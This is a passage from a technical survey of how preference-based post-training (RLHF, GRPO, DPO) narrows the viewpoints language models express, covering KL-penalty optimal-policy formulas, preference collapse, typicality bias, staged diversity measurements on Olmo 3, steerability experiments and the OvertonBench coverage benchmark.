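|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 49% | 40% | 27% | 1.8% |
| 60/40 | 40% | 1.7% | 0.004% | 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| 80/20 | 20% | 0.0001% | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10⁶⁰ |

Even a 51/49 split, which is close to indifference, becomes near-certainty at the smallest β. This affects style as well as opinions. If annotators very slightly prefer surveys that say "critics argue" over ones that say "opponents worry", the optimal policy can end up using the first phrase nearly every time.

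These figures depend on the scale of the rewards. Only $r/\beta$ enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. GRPO divides scores by their spread, which has roughly the effect of a smaller $\beta$ when answers nearly tie.

The reward gap is also the same whether the 60/40 split comes from two groups with firm, opposing preferences or from people who would each pick the favoured answer 60% of the time.

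### RLHF as a voting rule

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, interpret this result through social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They prove that if a proportion $p$ of raters prefers answer $y$ to a single alternative, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; p^{1/\beta}$$

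where ∝ means "is proportional to". The proof combines the two steps above: an accurate reward model makes $e^{r}$ proportional to $p$, and the RLHF optimum raises $e^{r}$ to the power $1/\beta$. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises the population's preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power.

If β is 1 and the reference model is even-handed, the result resembles proportional representation, in which each view appears as often as people prefer it. As β shrinks, the result approaches a winner-takes-all election, in which only the most preferred view appears.

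Slocum and colleagues extend the result to more than two answers, with $p$ now meaning the proportion of people who like an answer best. This version requires that a single set of scores can describe everyone's choices, which rules out circular preferences. In one example, a multiple-choice question about the best way to reduce income inequality, they suppose that 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer equal probability, the formula implies that the trained model picks the higher minimum wage about 99.996% of the time.

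The favoured answer can also be a balanced one. Suppose 45% of annotators like an overview of the assisted dying debate best, 30% an essay in favour and 25% an essay against. At a β of 0.1, the optimal policy produces the overview 98% of the time. This would fit the uniform "both" answers that Lake and colleagues got from Llama 2's chat version. The same arithmetic can therefore produce a partisan model or one that gives everyone the same overview, depending on what the annotators prefer.

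The second outcome may suit a developer who wants Overton pluralism, since each answer is supposed to cover all the reasonable views, but it still reduces variety among the surveys. They can differ in which arguments they include and how they arrange them, and under the formula the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring kind. This also makes later training harder, because GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples. If nearly every survey mentions the same two arguments, few samples will include a third for a coverage reward to reinforce.

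Exaggerating the majority's choice can sometimes help. Slocum and colleagues mention that raters disagreed 37% of the time in their training dataset, and cite work attributing much of this to random noise. If people misread answers or click carelessly, favouring the majority filters out these errors, as a majority vote would. This defence works for errors about vaccines, but on assisted dying the 40% haven't made a mistake that training should correct.

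### Rare views that are equally good

A minority view that annotators rate as highly as the alternatives remains as unlikely relative to them as it was in the reference model, because equal rewards make the second term of the log-ratio zero for any value of β.

Suppose 2% of the reference model's answers support a law that allows assisted dying but keeps doctors out of it, while 40% support assisted dying supervised by doctors. If annotators rate the two views equally, the optimal policy still produces the second 20 times as often as the first. Both can become more frequent if the policy drops worse answers, but the ratio between them stays the same. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model but doesn't change this ratio.

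A rare view needs a higher reward than a common one to appear as often. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the required lead is β times the logarithm of the reference model's odds of giving the common view rather than the rare one. If those odds are 20 to 1 and β is 0.1, the lead is about 0.3, which means that 57% of annotators would have to prefer the rare view. When β is small, tiny differences in reward determine which view dominates. At a β of 0.01, for example, the required lead is only 0.03, and a lead much larger than that would make the rare view dominate.

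In practice, equal rewards may not preserve the original odds. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, for a random number that was either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. They repeated ordinary training across a range of β values, and in all but one run the model ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which it had favoured from the start. According to the formula, the ratio of 2s to 1s should have stayed the same.

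Random sampling is one likely reason. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse GRPO without a KL penalty on problems with several correct answers:

1. By chance, or because the policy already favours it, one correct answer appears more often in a group than another.
2. Every correct answer in the group gets the same advantage, so the more frequent one receives more reinforcement in total.
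3. This makes it more likely to appear in the next group, and the gap grows.
4. The rarer answer eventually stops appearing, and the policy has no samples from which to relearn it.

A small simulation with three correct answers confirmed these steps. Even when all three started out equally likely, GRPO collapsed onto one of them, and chance determined which. In groups of 64 answers, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, a view with a 0.1% probability per answer appears in only about 6% of groups.

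Lochab and colleagues set β to zero, so their analysis doesn't fully explain collapse in runs that had a penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, offers another explanation that applies when rewards are either 0 or 1. In theory, as β approaches zero, the optimal policy drops invalid answers and keeps the valid ones in the reference model's proportions. But a real network may be unable to represent that mixture exactly, and then the objective determines which imperfect substitute training favors.

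Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, three of them valid. One policy gives valid answers 93% of the time, in the same proportions as the reference model. Another gives valid answers 98% of the time, but 88% of its output is a single answer. With these numbers, the narrow policy scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.064, because its five extra points of validity then outweigh its larger KL penalty. On a contested question, a policy might similarly replace a range of arguments with one that it can produce reliably.

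### Preference collapse

The reference model's bias can also outweigh a clear majority preference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the trained model virtually ignores minority preferences. In their first example, preferences split 51/49, and maximising the reward without any penalty means always giving the answer that 51% prefer.

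With a KL penalty, the trained model's answers also depend on the reference model. For two answers and a β of 1, the probability that the trained model gives an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability of giving it times the share of annotators who favour it. If 60% of annotators favour the case for assisted dying but the reference model makes that case only 10% of the time, the products are 0.6 × 0.1 for and 0.4 × 0.9 against. The trained model then argues in favour about 14% of the time. If the reference model gave each answer half the time, the trained model would match the annotators' split exactly at this β. If the reference model never gave one of the answers, the trained model wouldn't either, no matter how many annotators favoured it.

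Xiao and colleagues stress that even a perfect reward model wouldn't solve this problem, because the bias enters through the reference model. The more common complaint is that one reward model can't capture a diverse population. Both problems can occur together.

To see whether the extreme case occurs in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and from a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, and compared the answers' probabilities. The reference model very often gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. This is weaker evidence about viewpoints than it looks, because the probability of a text shrinks with every added token, so a short answer can be far more probable than a long one that takes the same side. Xiao and colleagues themselves suspect that length explains part of the result. A test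 for viewpoints would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts expressing each view.

### The pull of familiar wording

So far, the annotators have judged only the merits of an answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people also favour text that is familiar and easy to process, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

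where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's actual usefulness, α is the strength of the bias and ε is noise. The reference model's log probability serves as the measure of typicality, since a model trained on an enormous amount of text gives higher probability to conventional wording.

In the HelpSteer dataset, people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 when typicality was measured with probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 with another base model, GLM 4.5. Going from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference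 datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance would predict.

Putting this reward into the optimal-policy formula gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore no longer preserves the reference model's odds between two equally useful wordings. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and a 60/40 split becomes about 94/6. These figures are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer.

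Some of the effect may also come from a reasonable preference for better writing. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer, and clear prose is often predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective. HelpSteer's correctness ratings can't distinguish a preference for familiar text from a preference for clear text, so α probably overstates the bias somewhat.

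Collecting more of the same data wouldn't remove the annotators' taste for conventional text, because *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it. The same paper found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model either less or more varied than its target, so not every stage of post-training narrows a model's output. Replacing the annotators with a judge model may not help much, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that judge models favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it.

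None of these tests focused on contested questions, but typicality bias probably affects answers to those too. A survey that opens with "this is a complex issue" and gives supporters and critics a paragraph each is very conventional. If annotators compare it with an equally accurate survey built around an unfamiliar argument, typicality bias favours the conventional one. Ordinary preference training could therefore start pushing models toward this template before anyone adds a reward for viewpoint coverage.

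### Whether the KL penalty prevents collapse

The KL penalty keeps the probability of every view the reference model can express above zero, but that probability can still be negligible. With an 80/20 split on assisted dying and a β of 0.1, the minority's answer appears about once in a million samples.

*ARMOR* (2026) puts part of the blame on the form of the penalty, called reverse KL, which costs a policy little for abandoning valid answers. An alternative is forward KL, which averages over the reference model's answers instead of the policy's and so grows quickly when the policy drops one of them. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimal policy for this penalty as well:

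$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a number larger than any reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the 60/40 example, this leaves the minority view with about 11% at a β of 0.1, compared with 1.7% under reverse KL. At a β of 0.01 it has about 1.2%, while reverse KL leaves it with practically nothing. So forward KL is gentler, though it still shrinks a 40% minority to a small fraction of its size. It also keeps the reference model's odds when rewards are equal, so it doesn't help rare views catch up.

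Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues argue that it does, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the loss to reward maximisation. These positions are closer than they sound, because Slocum and colleagues object that the penalty gives variety too little weight. They split it into one part that rewards variety and another that rewards staying close to the reference model, both weighted by β, which they consider too small for variety. Removing the penalty would reduce diversity further, since the best policy would then always give the top-scoring answer. The penalty seems better described as a weak protection, tied to a reference model that has leanings of its own.

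In practice, training often stops before reaching the optimum, so a model may keep more variety than these formulas predict. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the bias, but the policy still moves towards the same narrow target.

The remaining option is to raise β, but this makes false answers more likely on other questions. Suppose annotators prefer the correct answer that vaccines don't cause autism to the false answer that they do by 85 to 15, and the reference model gives each equally often. At a β of 0.1, the optimal policy gives the false answer about once in 34 million times. At a β of 1, which would preserve the 60/40 split on assisted dying, it gives the false answer 15% of the time.

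## How much diversity post-training has been found to remove

Published measurements of how much variety post-training removes range from no meaningful loss to a fall of almost 80%. Much of that spread depends on whether the researchers compared the opinions a model picks in a survey, the meaning of its written answers, or just its choice of words. The same model can lose variety on one of these measures and gain it on another.

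### Opinion surveys and summaries

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models, and the developers had trained the other five further to suit human preferences. For each question, the researchers compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of people who chose it. If a question has $N$ ordered options, the match is

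$$1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}, D_{\text{people}})}{N-1}$$

where each $D$ is a distribution over the options and $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is the least amount of probability, multiplied by the number of steps it has to move, that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose everyone surveyed answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores about 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

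OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. It approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which Santurkar and colleagues call close to a caricature of the groups whose opinions it resembled.

The group scores help separate this loss of variety from political slant. The older base model davinci matched liberals and very conservative people about equally well, at 0.774 and 0.772. For text-davinci-003, the scores were 0.721 and 0.661. It matched liberals better than very conservative people, but it matched even liberals less well than davinci did, probably because liberals disagree with one another and text-davinci-003 nearly always gave one answer. OpenAI published too little about these models to be sure that feedback training explains the whole difference. Telling a model which group to represent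 helped a little but didn't close the gaps between groups.

Sorensen and colleagues ran a similar test on base models and their post-trained versions from the LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-3 families. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to compare the models' answers on global opinion questions with those of people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Every post-trained model was further from the human answers than its base model. Gemma's distance from Americans rose from 0.36 to 0.52, and that of the larger Llama 2 model rose from 0.37 to 0.53. By comparison, the distance between Americans and Japanese was 0.26. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-3's distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44, but Sorensen and colleagues weren't sure that the model they used as its base was actually a base model.

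Each option in both tests is a position, so the tests do measure diversity of viewpoints, but only across answers. A chatbot that would write "there are good arguments on both sides" has to pick a letter in these tests, and its probabilities may not reflect what it would tell a user.

Free text needs other measures of diversity. In work presented in 2024, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared models after RLHF with models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. They measured diversity per input (among several outputs for one prompt) and across inputs (among outputs for different prompts). For each, they used three metrics, based on distinct word sequences, similarity of content, and whether outputs contradict each other. RLHF reduced both kinds of diversity in summarisation but made no meaningful difference in instruction following, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion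 in LLMs*.

Diversity across inputs is this early work's closest measure of template convergence. But summaries are a poor guide to contested questions, because a consistent style is often welcome in a summary and the writer isn't supposed to add viewpoints.

### Several answers merged into one

Answers can differ less from one another without any view being lost. Lake and colleagues argue that post-training mostly preserves views, because it merges the useful answers and drops the poor ones.

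On their basic measure, they found less diversity after post-training, as the other studies did. They reduced each answer to its set of distinct word stems and divided the number of stems that two answers shared by the number found in either. On their controversial questions, the average overlap between two answers to the same question was 0.17 for the Llama 2 base model and 0.36 for the chat model. Long answers on the same subject share more words, so length may explain some of the increase. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers overlapped even more, at 0.45, though they averaged only 98 words to the chat model's 412.

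Lake and colleagues then looked for useful content that the chat model had dropped. For 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history was, they sampled five base-model answers for each chat answer. GPT-4 rated how fully the chat answer covered each base answer and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers that contained something the chat answer lacked tended to be unhelpful.

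This is the right kind of test because it checks whether anything of value disappeared, and its results make the larger claims about lost diversity look exaggerated. They are less reassuring about minority views. A view that the base model gives 2% of the time has only about a 10% chance of appearing in five samples, so the test could miss its absence from the chat model. GPT-4 has also had preference training, and may mark down a blunt one-sided argument for the same reasons that annotators do. Most of the 50 questions asked for information or advice, so they weren't much like the question of assisted dying.

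The merging explanation therefore works best for common views. If many of the base model's answers support assisted dying and many oppose it, an answer that presents both views has lost little. But it might still omit a less common view, such as that the law should allow assisted dying but keep doctors out of it.

### The stage at which variety falls

Most of these studies compare a base model with a finished one, so they don't show which training step reduces diversity. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy after each stage. They tested 13 copies, all with about seven billion parameters, on 15 tasks with 16 answers per prompt. Their main measure of diversity converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and averages the distance between pairs of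 answers.

Olmo 3's developers trained the same base model in three ways. "Think" began with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by two other models, and "Instruct" began with supervised fine-tuning on a broader mix of sources. Both then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on people's or models' choices between answers without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning came last. "RL-Zero" skipped the first two stages. The table shows the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.

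| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Reinforcement learning reduced diversity the least in this comparison. But it used checkable rewards and no KL penalty, so the result doesn't show that preference-based reinforcement learning would remove as little. RL-Zero's variety also came with lower accuracy. Its models got 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems right, compared with 93% for the finished Think model.

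Karouzos and colleagues attribute where diversity is lost mainly to the training data, because two teacher models with similar habits give the policy a narrow range of answers to copy. The Instruct route started its supervised fine-tuning from the already narrowed Think model and recovered 40% of the lost diversity on the median task. They acknowledge that this could be due to its broader data or just to retraining. An earlier paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), found that supervised and reward-based stages differ in whether they affect the variety in a model's next-token predictions or in its finished outputs, so a single cause is unlikely.

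A developer who adds a coverage reward at the last stage may therefore start with a model whose surveys are already alike. Karouzos and colleagues found that turning off the Think model's written reasoning lowered accuracy on hard tasks but left diversity unchanged.

#### Wording, meaning and stance

The Olmo results also show that whether training appears to reduce diversity depends on the measure. On a creative writing task, the Think model's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 with training, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

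On PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes contested topics, the Think model lost 78% of its variety of meaning, one of the largest falls in the study. The measure can't establish that viewpoints were lost, because two essays on assisted dying with the same layout and subject can have similar overall meanings even if one argues for it and the other against.

A third measure, which uses a model trained to detect contradictions between texts, comes closer to measuring stance. On PRISM, the Think model's answers still contradicted one another on balance, but the Instruct model's no longer did. The Instruct model had therefore probably lost some variety of stance, while the Think model's loss may have been more in form than in stance. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining contradictions reflected several coherent positions or just confusion, and they say none of their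 measures can be used to identify which perspectives have disappeared.

They also reply to Lake and colleagues. On six tasks with checkable results, they remeasured diversity among only the correct answers. If training had merely removed errors, the correct answers would have stayed as varied as before. On one coding test, less than 10% of the loss remained after this filtering, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. On mathematics 57% to 64% remained, and on a test of following precise instructions 83% did. They conclude that the loss comes partly from removing errors and partly from less variety among correct answers, in proportions that depend on the task.

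That is convincing for mathematics and code, but nobody can filter answers about assisted dying by correctness. The comparison also doesn't address the other half of Lake and colleagues' argument, because the distance between answers doesn't show how many views each one contains.

#### Sameness between models

Different companies' models may have narrowed in the same direction. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) as finding that post-trained models' outputs are highly alike across many model families and sizes. If this extends to contested questions, a user who takes the assisted dying question to a second company's assistant may get much the same survey, with the same arguments left out, even if each assistant merges several views into one answer.

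Narrowing also appears in tasks that don't involve opinions. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes experiments in which models stand in for a population of different people, associating words with colours and judging how similar concepts are. The result suggests that post-training affects more than politically sensitive answers, but it isn't evidence about viewpoints.

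### Losing the ability to take the other side

A narrow default is less of a problem if users can still get another view by asking for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this by training models toward one side of a disagreement and checking at intervals how well the models could still take the other side.

Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. The dilemmas cover six dimensions of cultural difference proposed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, including individualism against collectivism and tolerance of uncertainty against a wish for structure. In one dilemma about travel, the choice is between a detailed plan and a flexible one. Both are reasonable, so a model that can't choose one of them has lost a legitimate answer.

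Dierking and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model toward each end, or pole, of each dimension, which makes twelve runs per model. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also tried DPO on the first and RLHF on the second. They kept about half of the questions for testing, including every question about work or family, and measured three things:

- **Default:** how often the model favours the trained side when the question is neutral.
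- **Steerability:** how often it follows an instruction to answer from a given side. A question counts only if the model follows the instruction for both sides.
- **Recognition:** how often it can tell which action matches a description of one side. Again, it has to be right for both.

A model that guessed at random would pass the second and third tests on about a quarter of the questions, and a model that always chose the same action would never pass.

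The table gives the results for Llama-3.1 on questions it hadn't trained on. The last column comes from a follow-up experiment in which the researchers trained the one-sided models further, using only recognition questions. The lower rows come from a repeat with real survey questions, where the two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans.

| Test | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
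|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values: default on trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Cultural values: steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Cultural values: recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Political survey: default on trained side | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| Political survey: steerability | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Political survey: recognition | 13% | 33% | 64% |

(The default starts at 50% because the figures average runs toward opposite sides.)

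One-sided training on cultural values nearly eliminated steerability. When steering failed, the model chose the trained side's action whichever side the instruction named. All three models' defaults shifted almost completely within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The effect was just as strong on questions about work and family, so the models had learned a general preference for one side of a value rather than memorised answers.

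#### Can't or won't

A model might fail to take the other side because it refuses to, or because it can no longer tell what that side would choose. The recognition test was meant to distinguish these two causes. On most questions where steering failed, recognition also failed, and plain refusal accounted for only a small share of the failures.

The follow-up experiment strengthens the evidence that steerability is linked to recognition. Its training included no instructions to adopt a side, yet steerability recovered along with recognition, from near zero to over 90%. The default mostly stayed where the one-sided training had put it, so a developer could apparently restore steerability while keeping a chosen default.

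The experiment doesn't prove that lost recognition causes lost steerability. Dierking and colleagues point out that the two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so practice on one may carry over to the other. The repair also had side effects. By the end of one of the twelve runs, only 21% of the free-text answers were valid.

#### What happens in prose

The loss was less complete when Dierking and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options and had the models answer in their own words. A judge model rated the answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as balanced. Training on multiple-choice questions alone moved Llama-3.1's default rating from 4.00 to 6.09, toward the trained side. When the model was told to take the opposing side, its answers averaged 6.28 in the requested direction before training and still averaged 5.12 afterwards.

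So the same model that almost never picked the opposing side's action from a pair could still argue for that side in prose, only less firmly. The prose result is more relevant to someone who wants help writing the case against assisted dying. But a weaker argument is still a loss to that person, who may not notice it.

#### Reward strength and divided annotators

In the RLHF runs, the researchers varied the KL coefficient (their β is its inverse). With the coefficient at 0.2, Llama-3.1's default barely moved, and the trained side won on 52% of questions. At 0.05 it won on 69%, and at 0.02 and below, on at least 86%. The optimal-policy formula predicts this pattern.

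However, a larger KL coefficient didn't protect steerability in prose. Overall instruction-following scores fell with longer training at every setting, ending at 4.31 with a coefficient of 0.1 and 5.38 with 0.001. About a third of the free-text answers were invalid at both of these settings, so the order may not mean much. Still, the results don't support the idea that a strong KL penalty keeps opposing views available.

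DPO on GPT-4.1 mini separated the two kinds of loss more clearly. The model's default answers lost almost all their diversity at every penalty strength, but steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty and fell below 25% with the weakest. A model can therefore lose diversity in its default answers and still express other views on request.

Disagreement among annotators did little to preserve the minority view. To simulate this disagreement, Dierking and colleagues reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% of the training questions. At the weakest penalty, the trained side still won on 93% of test questions, about the same as the 92% with unanimous labels. The reward models had learned to favour the majority's side on nearly every question, including those with reversed labels, so the minority view had largely disappeared before reinforcement learning began. With 45% of the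 labels reversed, the trained side won on 70% of test questions.

#### How far the results carry over

The political survey is closest to what concerns a developer of a balanced assistant, and its results are weaker. Steerability fell by 15 percentage points, while recognition rose during one-sided training. Before any of this training, Llama-3.1 was already poor at both and gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the questions. Dierking and colleagues think the losses were smaller mainly because there was less to lose and the signal was harder to learn. That may be right, but the larger losses come from simple dilemmas that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked.

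Every question in these experiments has exactly two answers, which leaves out compromises and views that don't fit on the scale. The training was one-sided by design, whereas real post-training mixes many aims. Each configuration had only one run. Dierking and colleagues don't claim to describe released models, although they cite earlier work that found released instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base versions.

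They also didn't train any model toward "both", which is what a coverage reward would do. Intensive training on balanced surveys might make it harder to get a one-sided case on request, or it might keep both sides' arguments in use, which would protect recognition. These data don't show which would happen, so a developer should test steerability before and after adding such a reward. For the default itself, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, which controls how often each perspective appears across answers.

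### Models that vary too much

All of this could give the impression that training only ever narrows. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, argues that supervised fine-tuning has no such built-in direction. It compares models with people by asking how often two independent answers to the same question coincide. If $q(a)$ is the model's probability of giving answer $a$ and $p(a)$ is the share of people who give it, the collision ratio is

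$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much. Suppose people split 60/40 on assisted dying and a model's answers split 98/2. Two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time and two of the model's answers agree 96% of the time, so $R$ is about 1.85.

Some models varied too much, with ratios below 1, but only in the experiments on code and artificial languages. Two small Qwen models wrote programs more varied in structure than people's accepted solutions to the same problems, while two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Some small networks trained on artificial languages also varied too much when they had seen few examples. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models varied too little, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth was closest to the human level.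 The excess diversity in code and artificial text therefore does little to weaken the findings on viewpoints.

The narrowing could be reversed, which is the more useful result for viewpoints. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 real survey answers, every model's median ratio was within 10% of the human level of 1 on every survey. Fine-tuning on too little data could move a model away from that level. One Qwen model began near it, but its ratio rose to 2.22 on one survey before recovering. This was ordinary supervised fine-tuning toward a known human distribution, which is a different task from satisfying annotators.

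A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that a model's opinions are split the way people's are, either. A model that reversed the 60/40 split on assisted dying would score exactly 1, because the squared shares add up to the same total. If the answers are whole texts, a model that gave every user the same fair survey of the debate would count as collapsed, because its answers would vary far less than people's do.

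## Measuring whether an answer represents the views people hold

Measures of variety between answers can't distinguish a model that gives everyone a fair survey of the assisted dying debate from one that gives everyone a stock answer, because both give similar answers each time. To tell them apart, a tester has to measure coverage by comparing a single answer with the views people hold. This requires a list of views and a way to decide whether an answer represents each one, and published methods differ on both.

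### Asking the people who hold each view

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, get both from members of the public. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are about American politics, such as gun control and tariffs, and 45 are about values and everyday life, such as "Is piracy theft?" The 1,208 participants matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant did the following for three of the questions:

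1. Write a short statement of their own view.
2. Read answers from eight models, in random order, and rate from 1 to 5 how well each one represented their perspective.
3. Vote "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.

An algorithm then groups people who voted alike, choosing the number of groups separately for each question. Each group, or cluster, stands for one viewpoint. An answer covers that viewpoint if the cluster's mean rating of it is at least 4, which means "mostly represented". The coverage of model $M$ on question $x$ is

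$$\text{Coverage}(M,x) = \frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y \in W(x)} \mathbf{1}\{y \in M(x)\}$$

where $W(x)$ is the set of viewpoints and the term in the sum is 1 if the answer covers viewpoint $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of participants who hold it.

The unweighted and weighted scores can differ a lot. The gun control question had six viewpoints. Suppose an answer represents only two of them: the call for stricter laws, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position that accepts regulation but affirms gun rights, held by about 5%. Its unweighted score is 0.33 (two of six), but its weighted score is about 0.66, the two shares added together. OpenAI's o4-mini got these scores on this question, and the other seven models got zero on both versions.

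It's unlikely that seven models left out the case for stricter gun laws. More likely, many supporters of stricter laws found their view in the answer but rated the answer below 4 because they thought the other views diluted theirs. If so, the benchmark measures how well represented people feel, not which views an answer contains, and even an answer that included every view might not score 1.

Using the mean rating also makes the test stricter in some cases than the definition it is based on. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a view as covered when a majority of its holders feel represented. But if 60% of a cluster rate an answer 4 and 40% rate it 2, the mean is 3.2 and the view counts as missing, even though a majority feel represented.

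The table compares the models' overall scores, adjusted for differences between questions, with some reference points.

| Answer | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Covers one viewpoint per question (the largest, for the weighted score) | 0.169 | 0.524 |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3, the highest-scoring model | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| Covers every viewpoint that any of the eight models covered | 0.687 | 0.768 |

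The average model covers more viewpoints than an answer that satisfies only one cluster, but its weighted score is lower than if it had satisfied only the largest cluster. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large clusters may be noisier, though dilution would also explain this result. Nearly a third of the viewpoints were not covered by any model. Unweighted scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.42, and only the lowest-scoring model, Gemma 3 27B, differed significantly from the average, so most of the ranking means little.

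The models' ranking also depends on the subject. DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions, scoring 0.219 to o4-mini's 0.358, but led on the other questions, scoring 0.492 to o4-mini's 0.395. A developer should therefore test a model on the kinds of questions its users will ask. In an earlier workshop version of the study, with 100 participants and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues ranked o4-mini first.

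The clusters are partly convincing. Participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own cluster and 49% of those from other clusters, so the clusters differ, but many overlap. Some are also tiny, because only about 60 people answered each question. On workplace diversity programmes, one of the four clusters appears to have been a single person, whose rating decided a quarter of each model's score. On firing government workers, the algorithm split participants into 19 clusters. Counting very small clusters includes rare views that a minimum level of support would exclude, but a single participant's rating is weak evidence that an answer represents a view.

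### A judge model in place of participants

The human ratings cover only those eight models, released between late 2024 and spring 2025. To score newer models without a new survey, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. It predicts a participant's rating of an answer, using the participant's written view and their ratings of the other answers to the same question. On the political questions, its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale. Predictions that just averaged the participant's other ratings were off by 0.70, so the judge's use of the texts improved accuracy only slightly.

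The paper's main figure for the judge is more impressive, a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. To calculate it, the researchers replaced one model's human ratings at a time with the judge's predictions and compared the resulting ranking with the original. In each comparison, the other seven models kept their human ratings, so most of the order was bound to stay the same. The judge's own scores for all eight models have a rank correlation of only about 0.26 with the human scores.

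Claude 3.7 Sonnet accounts for much of the disagreement. It scored 0.226 based on participants' ratings, the second-lowest score, but 0.329 from the judge, the highest. This error of about 0.10 is large because the best and worst scores based on participants' ratings differ by only 0.14. Without Claude, the rank correlation rises to about 0.68.

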